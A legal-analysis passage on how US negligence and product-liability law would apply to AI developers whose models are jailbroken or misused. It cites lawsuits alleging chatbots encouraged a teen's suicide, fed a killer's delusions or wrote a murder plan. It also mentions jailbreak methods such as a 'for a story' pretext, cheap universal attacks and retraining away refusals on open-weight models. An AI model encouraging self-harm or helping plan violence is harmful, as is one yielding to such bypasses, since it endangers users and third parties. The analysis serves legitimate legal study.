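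Knowing about a weakness also raises the level of care the developer owes, because P is higher than it would otherwise have assumed. The developer in the invented example has installed its second filter and reasonably declined the $30 million layer. Before release, its testers find a jailbreak that beats both filters. The yearly chance of harm turns out to be 3%, and the extra layer would cut it to 1%. The layer would now prevent $40 million in expected harm, more than it costs, so the developer has to add it or find something cheaper that works as well.

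Weil's prediction is more convincing if the developer knows of a weakness but has no worthwhile way to fix it. The developer in the original example knew about its 0.8% risk and was entitled to leave it unaddressed. If no additional safeguard would help, the remaining options are to withhold the model or limit who can use it, and scholars disagree about whether negligence law can require that. Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for it. Weil has argued in later work that negligence law likewise does not cover a developer's decision to carry out a dangerous activity, if it does so carefully.

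Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a substantial residual risk can be careless, and that courts sometimes find that a defendant should not have gone ahead at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He argues that society tolerates scenic detours but does not similarly tolerate releasing a dangerous AI system on the grounds that its harms are hard to prevent. He found that AI developers facing claims over a model's dangerous behavior said they had taken reasonable precautions, and he found none that argued nobody could have predicted or prevented the behavior.

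Ramakrishnan's reply is persuasive for models that misbehave on their own, such as one that encourages a child to commit suicide, but less so for jailbreaks. The drug in the Pennsylvania court's example is too harmful for anyone to use, while a model that criminals can jailbreak may benefit millions of harmless users, which counts against withholding it. Ramakrishnan himself is more cautious about misuse. He says it is unclear how much liability developers should face for enabling it, and that judges may need to dismiss many of these claims early, as they have dismissed claims that car dealers should check whether buyers have a driver's license. The misuser's own crime gives the developer a further defense.

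A claimant can avoid much of this disagreement by accepting the developer's decision to release the model and challenging only how it was released. A company that knows its cybersecurity safeguards break within hours could offer the most dangerous functions only to vetted customers, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-6 Astra. Restricting a few functions is far less burdensome than withholding the whole model, and a jury can weigh it like any other precaution. Weil's prediction looks too confident when the developer knew of the weakness and had this option. Courts have had little chance to test the prediction, because most of the suits Ramakrishnan lists concern chatbots' effects on vulnerable users.

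### Whether AI engineers have a standard of care

Choi favors negligence because it focuses on the people who build AI systems. He argues that rules based on technical features, such as the computing power used to train a model, let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. In a negligence suit, the court instead looks at what people did when they designed, tested and maintained the system. This suits safeguards that a company keeps changing after release, because their condition depends on recent decisions by its staff. The care expected can vary with the job. A court might expect a person who builds models to have the knowledge of someone with a doctorate in machine learning, but compare a person who cleans training data with an ordinary high school or college graduate.

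One objection is that engineers in this field have no settled standard for a court to apply. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that lawyers have struggled to develop negligence claims against software developers for this reason. Choi largely agrees about software. People have tried for decades to define reasonable development practices, but they still disagree, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer. He is somewhat more hopeful about a standard for AI, because there are few developers and they use similar methods.

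Choi suggests what he calls customary care, the standard that courts have traditionally applied to doctors and lawyers. Under this standard, professionals are liable only if they depart from an established practice, and they may follow a minority school of thought. Experts would have to testify about what AI companies actually do, which would make industry practice more public. Courts could still impose liability for obviously unacceptable practices.

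A customary-care standard for misuse safeguards would give up most of what claimants gain from *The T.J. Hooper*. If every leading developer released models that experts could break within hours, that would be the custom, and none of them would be liable for it. Because the industry has so few companies, each would also strongly influence the standard that applied to it. Medicine is also a weaker model for a custom-based standard than it once was. Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence* gives the traditional rule that professional custom sets the standard. But according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a 2024 Restatement of medical malpractice law adopted a "reasonable physician" standard, which customary practice informs but does not determine.

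The lack of a settled standard is also a smaller problem for some safeguards than for software in general. A jury can see without a theory of good engineering that a $58 attack broke one company's model but not its rivals' models. It will have more trouble deciding how long a developer should test, how strict its filters should be, or how many harmless requests it should block to stop one dangerous answer. More guidance may come from the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which the institute approved as a project in October 2024 to help courts and regulators apply existing tort law to AI. The institute scheduled a meeting on a draft for June 2026.

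## When a third party is harmed by another person's misuse

A third party injured by a user of the model must prove that the developer was careless about its safeguards. They must also persuade the judge that the developer owed strangers a duty of care, and connect the developer's carelessness to the injury even though the user deliberately committed a crime in between.

### Whether a developer owes strangers a duty

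Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe reasonable care to those they endanger. Conduct can be careless under section 19 because it foreseeably gives another person the chance to wrongfully harm someone. But under section 37, people who did not create a risk generally have no duty to protect others from it. For example, a train passenger who overhears a stranger planning a robbery need not tell anyone.

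Claimants can often describe the same chatbot conversation in two ways. If they say the model helped a user plan an attack, they accuse the developer of adding to the danger, and the ordinary duty applies. They need an exception to section 37 if they instead say the company saw the user's messages and should have called the police, because on that account the danger came from the user.

The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The legislature later narrowed the duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. An AI company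 does not treat its users and usually knows far less about them than a therapist knows about a patient. But when its staff review an account its systems flagged for violence, they may learn of a threat just as specific. A court could recognize a duty for those accounts without expecting the company to predict what every user will do.

A judge can rule on public policy grounds that a defendant owed no duty, even if the defendant created the risk. Ramakrishnan quotes a comment on section 19 that recommends this kind of review for ordinary commerce. An eye-catching roadside display will distract some drivers, and some buyers will misuse the cars and guns that shops sell, but the drafters thought it "troublesome" simply to send claims against the shops to juries. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's highest court ruled that employers owe no duty to keep workers from carrying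 COVID-19 home to their households. The court accepted that such infections were foreseeable but thought liability would burden the community too heavily.

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet and empties it. Few people would want to hold the developer liable just because its model taught well. He uses the example to argue against strict liability, but it also shows why a judge might limit a developer's duty of care in negligence. Still, he rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse.

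Gun lawsuits suggest where a judge might limit liability for another person's misuse. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of shooting victims accused gun makers of marketing and distributing handguns carelessly. New York's highest court held that the makers owed the victims no duty. A gun typically passed through distributors, dealers and other owners before reaching a criminal, so the makers had little control over who used it, and the number of possible claimants was very large.

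In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's highest court allowed a woman's claim against K-Mart for negligent entrustment, which applies when someone hands a dangerous object to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. K-Mart had sold a rifle to her former boyfriend after he drank a fifth of whiskey and nearly a case of beer. He shot her with it, leaving her quadriplegic.

A company that runs its own model is closer to K-Mart than to the gun makers, because it deals with each user directly and can refuse to serve them. A developer that releases an open-weight model is closer to the gun makers, because it loses control after the download. The K-Mart comparison is imperfect, since a clerk meets the buyer face to face, while an AI company's employees may never read the relevant conversation. The gun cases are also an incomplete guide, because in 2005 Congress barred most suits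 over the criminal misuse of guns, with an exception for negligent entrustment, and that law does not protect AI developers.

### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

If the judge finds a duty, the developer will probably argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause. Under Section 34 of the Restatement, when someone else's independent act also contributed to the harm, the careless party is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. A standard example is a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. The hunter is liable if the child shoots somebody, because the risk of a shooting is what made handing over the gun careless, but not if the child drops the gun and breaks somebody's toe.

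A foreseeable crime therefore does not automatically relieve the developer of liability. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out a filter against hacking, and a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The filter would have been meant to stop such crimes, so it would be odd to excuse the developer because a criminal caused the harm. Section 449 of the older Restatement (Second) has a similar rule that expressly covers criminal acts.

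Data-breach suits rest on the same reasoning. According to fathomai, a newsletter on AI policy, claimants often accuse companies of failing to install firewalls or ignoring known vulnerabilities. A company can foresee a hacker's crime because firewalls are meant to keep hackers out. But these companies have usually accepted the claimants' data for safekeeping, so their duty is easier to establish than a duty to strangers.

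The defense is stronger when the crime differs from the risk the developer was careless about. If a developer neglected only its safeguards against biological weapons, a fraud victim could not rely on that neglect, even if a user committed the fraud with the model's help. Jurors may also sympathize with the defense in any case of deliberate violence, because the attacker seems much more to blame than the company.

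The attacker's greater blame does not necessarily reduce what the developer pays. Section 14 of the Restatement's volume on apportionment recommends that a party who negligently failed to protect someone from a specific risk of intentional harm also be liable for the attacker's share of the damages. States differ on this, which matters to victims because attackers rarely have enough money to compensate them.

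### Whether a jailbreak makes the crime less foreseeable

A developer can say that a user who jailbreaks a model has broken the terms of service and deliberately defeated a precaution, like a burglar who drills through a safe. A claimant can reply that the developer hired people to look for jailbreaks, found some, and published a warning that others probably exist. OpenAI published such a warning about GPT-6 Astra.

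The claimant has the better argument on foreseeability. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could anticipate the type of harm, not the exact way it came about, so the developer didn't have to predict the particular prompt. A developer's knowledge of the risks can also help a claim survive an early motion to dismiss. According to fathomai, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a user's suicide, let a negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the chatbot's developers knew of its risks.

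Ramakrishnan argues that people can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways that its developer has more trouble foreseeing and insuring against misuse than the maker of a diagnostic tool does. This difficulty helps the developer's defense when the misuse is unusual. It helps much less when the misuse involves hacking or biological weapons, because developers test for those dangers and build classifiers to detect them.

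The effort behind a jailbreak still matters to breach and causation. If the attacker used an easy, well-known technique, a careful developer would probably have blocked it. If an expert spent weeks inventing a new one, the developer may have taken reasonable care, and better safeguards might have failed too. The claim would then fail for lack of breach or causation, and the developer would not need to argue that jailbreaks are unforeseeable.

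An attempted jailbreak can make a user's intentions easier to see. A person who rewords a blocked request for break-in code 30 times gives the developer more evidence of intent than one who asks about a building's opening hours. Security researchers and bored teenagers also try to jailbreak models, so the attempts do not prove that the user plans a crime. But a developer that records repeated attempts and does nothing will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the crime.

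### Whether a stronger safeguard would have stopped this person

The injured third party must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Proving that the model helped the criminal is not enough, because a model with excellent safeguards might have given the same help. They need evidence that the criminal used this model, that the help made a difference, that a reasonable safeguard would have blocked it, and that the criminal would not have found a substitute.

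Suppose a reasonable filter would have had an 80% chance of stopping the attacker, and an attacker whom it stopped would have had a 50% chance of getting equivalent help from another model or a search engine. If s is the chance that the filter works and r is the chance of finding a substitute, the chance that the filter would have prevented the crime is

s × (1 − r) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

At 40%, the claimant fails the usual more-likely-than-not test. If the chance of finding a substitute were 25%, the result would be 60% and the claimant would succeed.

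The substitute may be a competitor's poorly protected model. FAR.AI needed only $58 to break Grok 4.5 in every field it tested, so a rival with somewhat better but still careless safeguards could argue that the criminal would have switched to Grok. If courts accepted this argument freely, each company could escape liability because the others were careless too. A claimant has a good reply when the defendant's model can do things that rival models cannot, or when the criminal had little skill and might have given up after a few refusals.

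Conversation logs can settle some of these questions. An expert could replay the criminal's prompts against a version of the model that has the missing filter to see whether it blocks them, though this wouldn't show what the person would have tried next. With an open-weight model, the victims may not even be able to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that a company can log how people use a model on its own servers but has no such record for a downloaded copy.

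Weil argues that it will be difficult to hold AI developers liable because a claimant must link the injury to the careless part of the developer's conduct, and he favors strict liability partly for this reason. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. His examples include the inference that the court allowed in *Zuchowicz* and the "heeding presumption", under which courts presume that a claimant who never received a warning would have followed it.

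A third case he cites, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), is especially relevant to missing safeguards. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths. A lifeguard could have witnessed the accident as well as attempted a rescue, so the motel's negligence had deprived the family of evidence. A victim could make the same argument against a developer that failed to keep reasonable monitoring records.

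Ramakrishnan's reply reduces Weil's problem but does not remove it. A judge who relaxes the rules still needs some reason to think the safeguard mattered. Jurors usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence that a developer was careless can make up for some doubt about what the attacker would otherwise have done.

### The Florida State University suits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, including Tiru Chabba. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, with claims including negligence, defective design and failure to warn. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, Joshi alleges that the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the area around the student union was busiest. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert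 someone when police may need to investigate. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role.

Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor of the shooting filed another federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims. It argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly argues that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously reveal an intent to kill.

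This is a substantial defense to the claim that ChatGPT's answers helped. A student can learn when the student union is busy by walking past it, so blocking that one answer would probably have changed nothing. The claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone avoids this problem, because no search engine or second chatbot would have called the police instead. But that claim depends on a duty to warn, which is difficult to establish under section 37. It also depends on what a reviewer would have learned from the full conversation, since questions that look harmless one at a time may look different together.

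OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment. If a court treats ChatGPT's answers as protected speech, that could limit liability for them no matter how foreseeable the harm was. In October, Joshi told the court that the amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The two sides were then still arguing over whether her suit could go ahead.

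### The Soelberg and North Carolina suits

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including his belief that his mother was spying on him. Adams was the third party, and her estate is suing in California state court, where a judge has consolidated the case with about a dozen others. Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court over his death.

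OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the case because of the parallel state suit. He refused on April 13, 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the chatbot caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same issue as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. Both cases can continue, but Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty or caused either death.

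Adams's estate may find it easier to answer the superseding-cause defense than a hacker's victim would. Section 34 concerns independent acts, and the estate argues that the killing was not independent, because ChatGPT helped produce the beliefs behind it. The estate would still have to prove that Soelberg would not have killed his mother without the chatbot.

James Gates of North Carolina, who survived an alleged poisoning by his estranged wife the year before, makes a related claim in a suit he filed in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that he brings nine causes of action against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his wife's false belief that he was abusive and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to kill him and escape punishment. Tom's Guide's *Man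 sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. That doesn't settle whether the company should have detected the conversation sooner. If North Carolina law applies, OpenAI may cite *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which the state's highest court said that people are not automatically liable merely because they possessed a legal but dangerous object that someone else used in a crime. But a chatbot that wrote a murder plan for a particular victim would have done much more than be available to a criminal. If Gates can prove that it wrote one, he will also have a good answer to the argument that his wife could have found general information about poisons elsewhere.

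### The Tumbler Ridge suits

The Tumbler Ridge suits depend most directly on what a company must do once it has noticed a dangerous user. OpenAI banned the attacker's account in June 2025, and she then opened a second one. In February 2026, at age 18, she killed her mother and brother at home and six people at a school, then herself. Seven suits by victims' families were already before a federal court in California when school staff and students began filing another 30 in September 2026, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026).

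The new claimants say that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning violence and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). They also allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims, according to NPR.

If the claimants can prove those allegations, they will have stronger evidence of knowledge than Joshi has described in Florida, because people inside the company would have recognized the danger and discussed it. OpenAI could still argue that *Tarasoff* covers only therapists, or that nothing in the messages identified a victim. The ban helps both sides, because it shows that the company acted but also that it considered the user dangerous enough to remove.

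The claimants' two complaints about the safeguards raise different problems of proof. If they say OpenAI should have kept the attacker from opening a second account, they must show that what she did with it contributed to the shooting and that she would not have turned to another chatbot. If they say the company should have called the police in June 2025, they must show that a warning would probably have led the police to prevent an attack about eight months later. Her access to other chatbots is irrelevant to that question, which depends on what officers already knew about her and what they had the power to do.

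## Design defects and altered products in United States product liability

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Some of Vandana Joshi's claims over the Florida State University shooting depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. In her complaint, she notes that OpenAI calls it one, according to Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the shooting, partly on the ground that ChatGPT cannot be a product. If the court agrees that it is not a product, the victims can still argue that OpenAI was careless, but they lose the claims that depend on the product's condition.

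The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as tangible property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count as products if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. A chatbot is not tangible, so a claimant has to argue that it meets this similarity test.

The best-known ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, in April 2023. She alleged that he became addicted within months and believed he was in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages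 with the character, and killed himself.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that the characters' messages were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Courts do not usually treat ideas, words or images as products, and Conway cited a case that rejected a product claim against a video game's makers over a stabbing the game had allegedly inspired. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when an injured person blamed it for distracting a driver. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

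Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective. She also said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the characters' output was speech. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants take an early appeal. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit. The case therefore ended without a trial or an appeal of the ruling. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's may give claimants false hope.

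Other courts can follow Conway's approach without deciding whether all software is a product. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) says courts instead consider whether a particular feature works like a product component, a safety mechanism or a control system. A federal court in California had already done this in suits that blamed social media features such as endless scrolling for harming teenagers. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, who practice at a law firm, note that even defendants who eventually win may first have to hand over records of their design decisions and internal tests.

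A filter that blocks dangerous requests looks like a safety mechanism, so a claim over a weak filter fits this approach well. But a jailbreak usually causes harm through what the model writes. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The same could be true of almost any harmful answer, since a stricter filter would have blocked it. A court might therefore find that her distinction makes it too easy to present a claim about content as a claim about design. A claimant has a better case if the model wrote working code for breaking into computers, which operates much like a tool, than if it explained something found in a chemistry textbook.

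### Two tests for a defective design

If the court accepts that the model is a product, the claimant must show that its design was defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its usefulness. Section 2(b) of the Restatement contains a version of the risk-utility test in which the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

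States use different tests, and some combine them. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) repeated New York's definition, which mentions both what the consumer would reasonably contemplate and whether the product's utility outweighs its danger.

The risk-utility test gives much the same answer as the Hand formula. In the invented example from the discussion of negligence, a design with two filters is a reasonable alternative to a design with one because the second filter prevents more harm than it costs, but adding the further layer is not reasonable because it costs more than it saves. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, quotes the view that society does not benefit from "excessively safe" products. Under that view, a developer should not keep adding filters just because each one makes a jailbreak harder.

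Judge Robert Smith wrote in his *Hoover* dissent that nobody can win a design-defect case without showing negligence. That is nearly true under section 2(b), but a product claim can still reach more defendants than a negligence claim can. A shop may be liable for selling a defective machine even if it had no part in the design. If a model is a product, a business that resells access to it might face similar liability for the developer's weak filter.

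The consumer expectations test can require more than reasonable care. In the invented example, someone injured despite the second filter has no negligence claim. But if the developer advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers, and a 14-year-old got past both filters by saying the question was for a story, a jury could find that parents reasonably expected the safeguards to withstand such a simple trick. Under this test, it would not matter that a better filter cost more than the harm it would prevent.

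The test can also require less of developers. Chatbot users increasingly know that jailbreaks exist, and OpenAI has published warnings that some jailbreaks probably work on its models. A developer could argue that an ordinary consumer expects safeguards to fail occasionally. If courts accepted that argument, developers could benefit from a reputation for weak safeguards.

Ordinary consumers also probably have no view on how many hours a biology filter should resist an expert. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. A jury could apply that test to the teenager's trick, but a sophisticated jailbreak would probably require expert evidence and the risk-utility test.

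Victims who never used the model had no expectations about its filters, but they can still bring product claims in some states. Florida extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976), which Conway cited in *Garcia*. A jury would have to consider instead what an ordinary user expected, or what the public expects of a company that sells a powerful model.

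### A rival's safeguard as the alternative design

*Hoover* shows how a claimant can prove that a safer design was available. In October 2004, 16-year-old Jessica Bowers was helping her stepfather dig fence holes with a borrowed tractor-powered machine. Her jacket caught on a bolt protruding from the spinning driveline, and she lost her right arm. The machine had come with a plastic shield over the bolt, but the shield had broken after years of contact with the ground, and the farmer who owned the machine had removed it.

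Bowers's expert proposed either a steel shield or a built-in guard that the machine would not run without. He said either would have worked without adding much to the cost. The manufacturer had received a prototype with a metal shield but rejected it after hearing that the metal could damage other parts, a claim it never tested. The jury awarded Bowers about $8.8 million, and New York's highest court upheld the verdict.

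An AI developer could face a similar problem if it rejected a stronger filter because it assumed the filter would block too many harmless requests. It would need test results to support that assumption, and a claimant could point to a rival that already used the filter. FAR.AI's toolkit broke Grok 4.5 cheaply but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which is good evidence that a developer could have built stronger safeguards.

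Even with that evidence, an expert would still have to explain which part of the rival's design the defendant should have used, whether it would have worked on the defendant's model, and whether it would have stopped the attack that caused the injury. The comparison must also include the harmless requests that Fable 5's strict classifiers block. The claim is easier to prove if the rival's model resists the attack and remains about as useful for ordinary work.

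A claimant can rely less on the developer's own repairs as evidence. Developers often fix a jailbreak soon after learning of it, which shows that a better safeguard was possible. But Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a claimant from using measures taken after an injury to prove that a product was defective. A judge may admit such evidence for another purpose, for instance if the developer disputes that a stronger filter was feasible. The rule does not bar evidence of a rival's filter that was in use before the injury.

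### Guards that buyers remove

A claimant who proves that a better design existed must still address the fact that the user defeated the safeguard. American courts have often considered a similar issue in suits over industrial machines. New York's cases are especially useful because its courts excuse even some makers who knew that buyers were defeating a guard.

Manufacturers in New York must design for unintended uses that are reasonably foreseeable. The state's highest court made an exception in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). The case, as Calabresi (1998) recounts in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*, involved a plastic molding machine that would not run unless its safety gate was closed. An employer cut holes in the gate so that the machine would run without its protection, and the machine injured a worker's hand. The manufacturer knew what the employer was doing.

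The court nevertheless rejected the worker's negligence and strict liability claims. It held that a manufacturer must sell a safe machine but need not design one that is "impossible to abuse" or whose safety features nobody can get around. The manufacturer is not responsible if a third party substantially changes the machine and destroys a key safety feature, even if the change was foreseeable. The court thought a broader duty would make manufacturers liable for every injury involving their products.

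Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, the same court allowed a claim over a forklift with an easily removed overhead guard, after a roll of paper fell on the operator's head. Removing the guard made the forklift more useful, and a jury could find that the manufacturer had purposely built it to be used without the guard. If so, removing the guard would not count as altering the product. A later New York ruling extends this reasoning to products built to "permit or encourage" use without a safety feature.

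The next dispute concerned warnings. Luis Liriano was 17 and had worked in a grocery store's meat department for a week when he lost his hand and part of his forearm in a grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard in or before 1961, and the store had removed it. Hobart began putting warnings on its new grinders in 1962, after learning that many buyers were removing the guards, but Liriano's machine had none.

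*Robinson* ruled out Liriano's claim that the design was defective. But in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can still be liable for failing to warn when an alteration to its product bars a design defect claim. A warning usually costs much less than a redesign, and a manufacturer that learns of a danger after the sale can still tell buyers about it. The jury had assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the store, and a second jury found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury.

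A federal appeals court upheld Liriano's verdict in 1999, reasoning that even if the danger of a meat grinder is obvious, a warning can tell workers that a guard exists and that they should use it. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, criticize the decision because it let the jury assume that a warning would have prevented the accident, although Liriano could not read English. They also note that the store had to destroy three rivets to remove the guard. Bowbeer was a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, but their point about causation is strong.

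In *Hoover*, the makers and sellers of the digging machine relied on *Robinson* because the farmer had removed the shield and never replaced it. A replacement cost $40 and took at most half an hour to install. The majority held that the removal did not automatically excuse them, because Bowers had evidence that the shield was badly designed. The manufacturer knew the shield could hit the ground and had not tested whether it would survive. Smith argued in his dissent that the ruling left *Robinson* with little effect, because a claimant in a design case always says that the original design was bad.

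### How far a jailbreak resembles a removed guard

Much of the reasoning in *Robinson* favors developers, because jailbreaking deliberately bypasses a safety feature and the court said that manufacturers do not have to prevent every such attempt. But jailbreaking a model on the developer's servers looks more like a foreseeable misuse than an alteration. The employer in *Robinson* cut into the machine, while a person who jailbreaks a hosted model types into the input box that the developer provides and leaves the model and its filters unchanged.

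The *Robinson* rule also covers changes made after a product leaves the manufacturer's possession and control, but a hosted model never leaves the developer's control. An AI company can change a filter for all its users at once, as Anthropic did when it restored Fable 5, whereas the manufacturer of a molding machine cannot visit every factory to repair a gate.

A developer could answer that the court's reasons also apply to software, so AI companies should not have to build filters that nobody can defeat, just as manufacturers do not have to build machines that nobody can abuse. This is a good argument against a duty of perfect robustness, but a weak excuse for a filter that fails against a simple and widely known attack, because under *Hoover* the safeguard itself can be defective.

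The farmer in *Hoover* was not trying to defeat the shield, which made it easier for the court to distinguish him from the employer in *Robinson*. A jailbreaker, like that employer, intends to defeat the safeguard, so a New York court could extend *Robinson* to hosted models. The better reading is that the court should first decide whether the safeguard was reasonably designed. A developer that spent a month on simulated attacks and fixed the weaknesses testers found would have much better evidence of reasonable design than the digger's manufacturer had.

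In another New York case, a criminal defeated a safeguard to hurt a stranger. In February 1986, Diane Elsroth took two Tylenol capsules from a new box and died of cyanide poisoning. The box was glued shut, and the bottle inside had a plastic seal around its cap and a foil seal over its mouth. An unknown person had opened the package, put cyanide in the capsules, and resealed everything so well that nobody noticed. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson*, Judge Goettel (1988) ruled for both the manufacturer and the grocery store without a trial.

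Goettel quoted the Food and Drug Administration's view that "tamper-proof packaging is not possible". The agency's rule instead required packaging that would show signs of tampering. He also rejected the argument that the store should have kept Tylenol behind the counter, since the same reasoning would apply to almost anything in a supermarket. AI developers can compare their position with the manufacturer's, especially if they use several layers of safeguards and an expert had to invent a new attack to get past them. The comparison is less helpful to a company with one cheap filter. Goettel's concern about supermarkets is also a weak argument against restricting a few hacking functions to vetted customers, because the public would keep access to the rest of the model.

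A developer that supplies a model without some of its usual safeguards cannot easily rely on *Robinson*. If a vetted organization misused Mythos 5, for example, it would not have removed a guard, because Anthropic supplies that version with some safeguards already lifted. As in *Lopez*, a court would have to consider whether the product was reasonably safe in that form, and the vetting would be an important factor.

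Warnings matter less when the user is a criminal, because a warning that a jailbroken model can write dangerous code will not stop someone who wants that code. They can matter when the claimant is a user or a parent. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known of its dangers, and Judge Conway let her failure-to-warn claim proceed.

### Open-weight models that users retrain

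*Robinson* fits an open-weight model much better. Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses to help with hacking, and someone downloads it, trains away the refusals and uses it to attack a hospital. That person has changed the product itself after it left the developer's control and destroyed a key safety feature. Under *Robinson*, the developer could win on the design claim even if it knew people would do this. But the machinery cases do not settle how the rule applies to software, and a court in another state might give more weight to foreseeability.

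The hospital's best answer would rely on *Lopez*. Developers publish a model's parameters so that others can adapt it, and some lawful users, such as security researchers, may find a model more useful without its refusals. The hospital could argue that the developer therefore built the model to be used without them. But permission to adapt a model does not necessarily include permission to remove its safeguards. The hospital's argument would be weaker if the license forbids removing them and stronger if the developer's marketing praises how easily users can do so.

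How easily a safeguard can be removed also matters, although it does not prove what the developer intended. The guard on Liriano's grinder apparently stayed in place for more than 30 years before someone destroyed the rivets, whereas refusal training on an open-weight model may last only until the first user decides to remove it. The hospital could also rely on *Hoover* to argue that refusals were a badly designed guard from the start, because the developer knew that ordinary attempts to remove them would succeed.

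To make that argument, the hospital would need a reasonable alternative design. The developer could have removed material about hacking from the training data, but it is uncertain how well that method works, and it could make the model worse at defending computers. The developer could also have kept the model on its own servers, but then nobody could have downloaded or adapted it, so a court might regard it as a different product rather than a safer version of the same one. The hospital would have a much stronger claim if another developer had released a similarly capable open-weight model whose safeguards were harder to remove.

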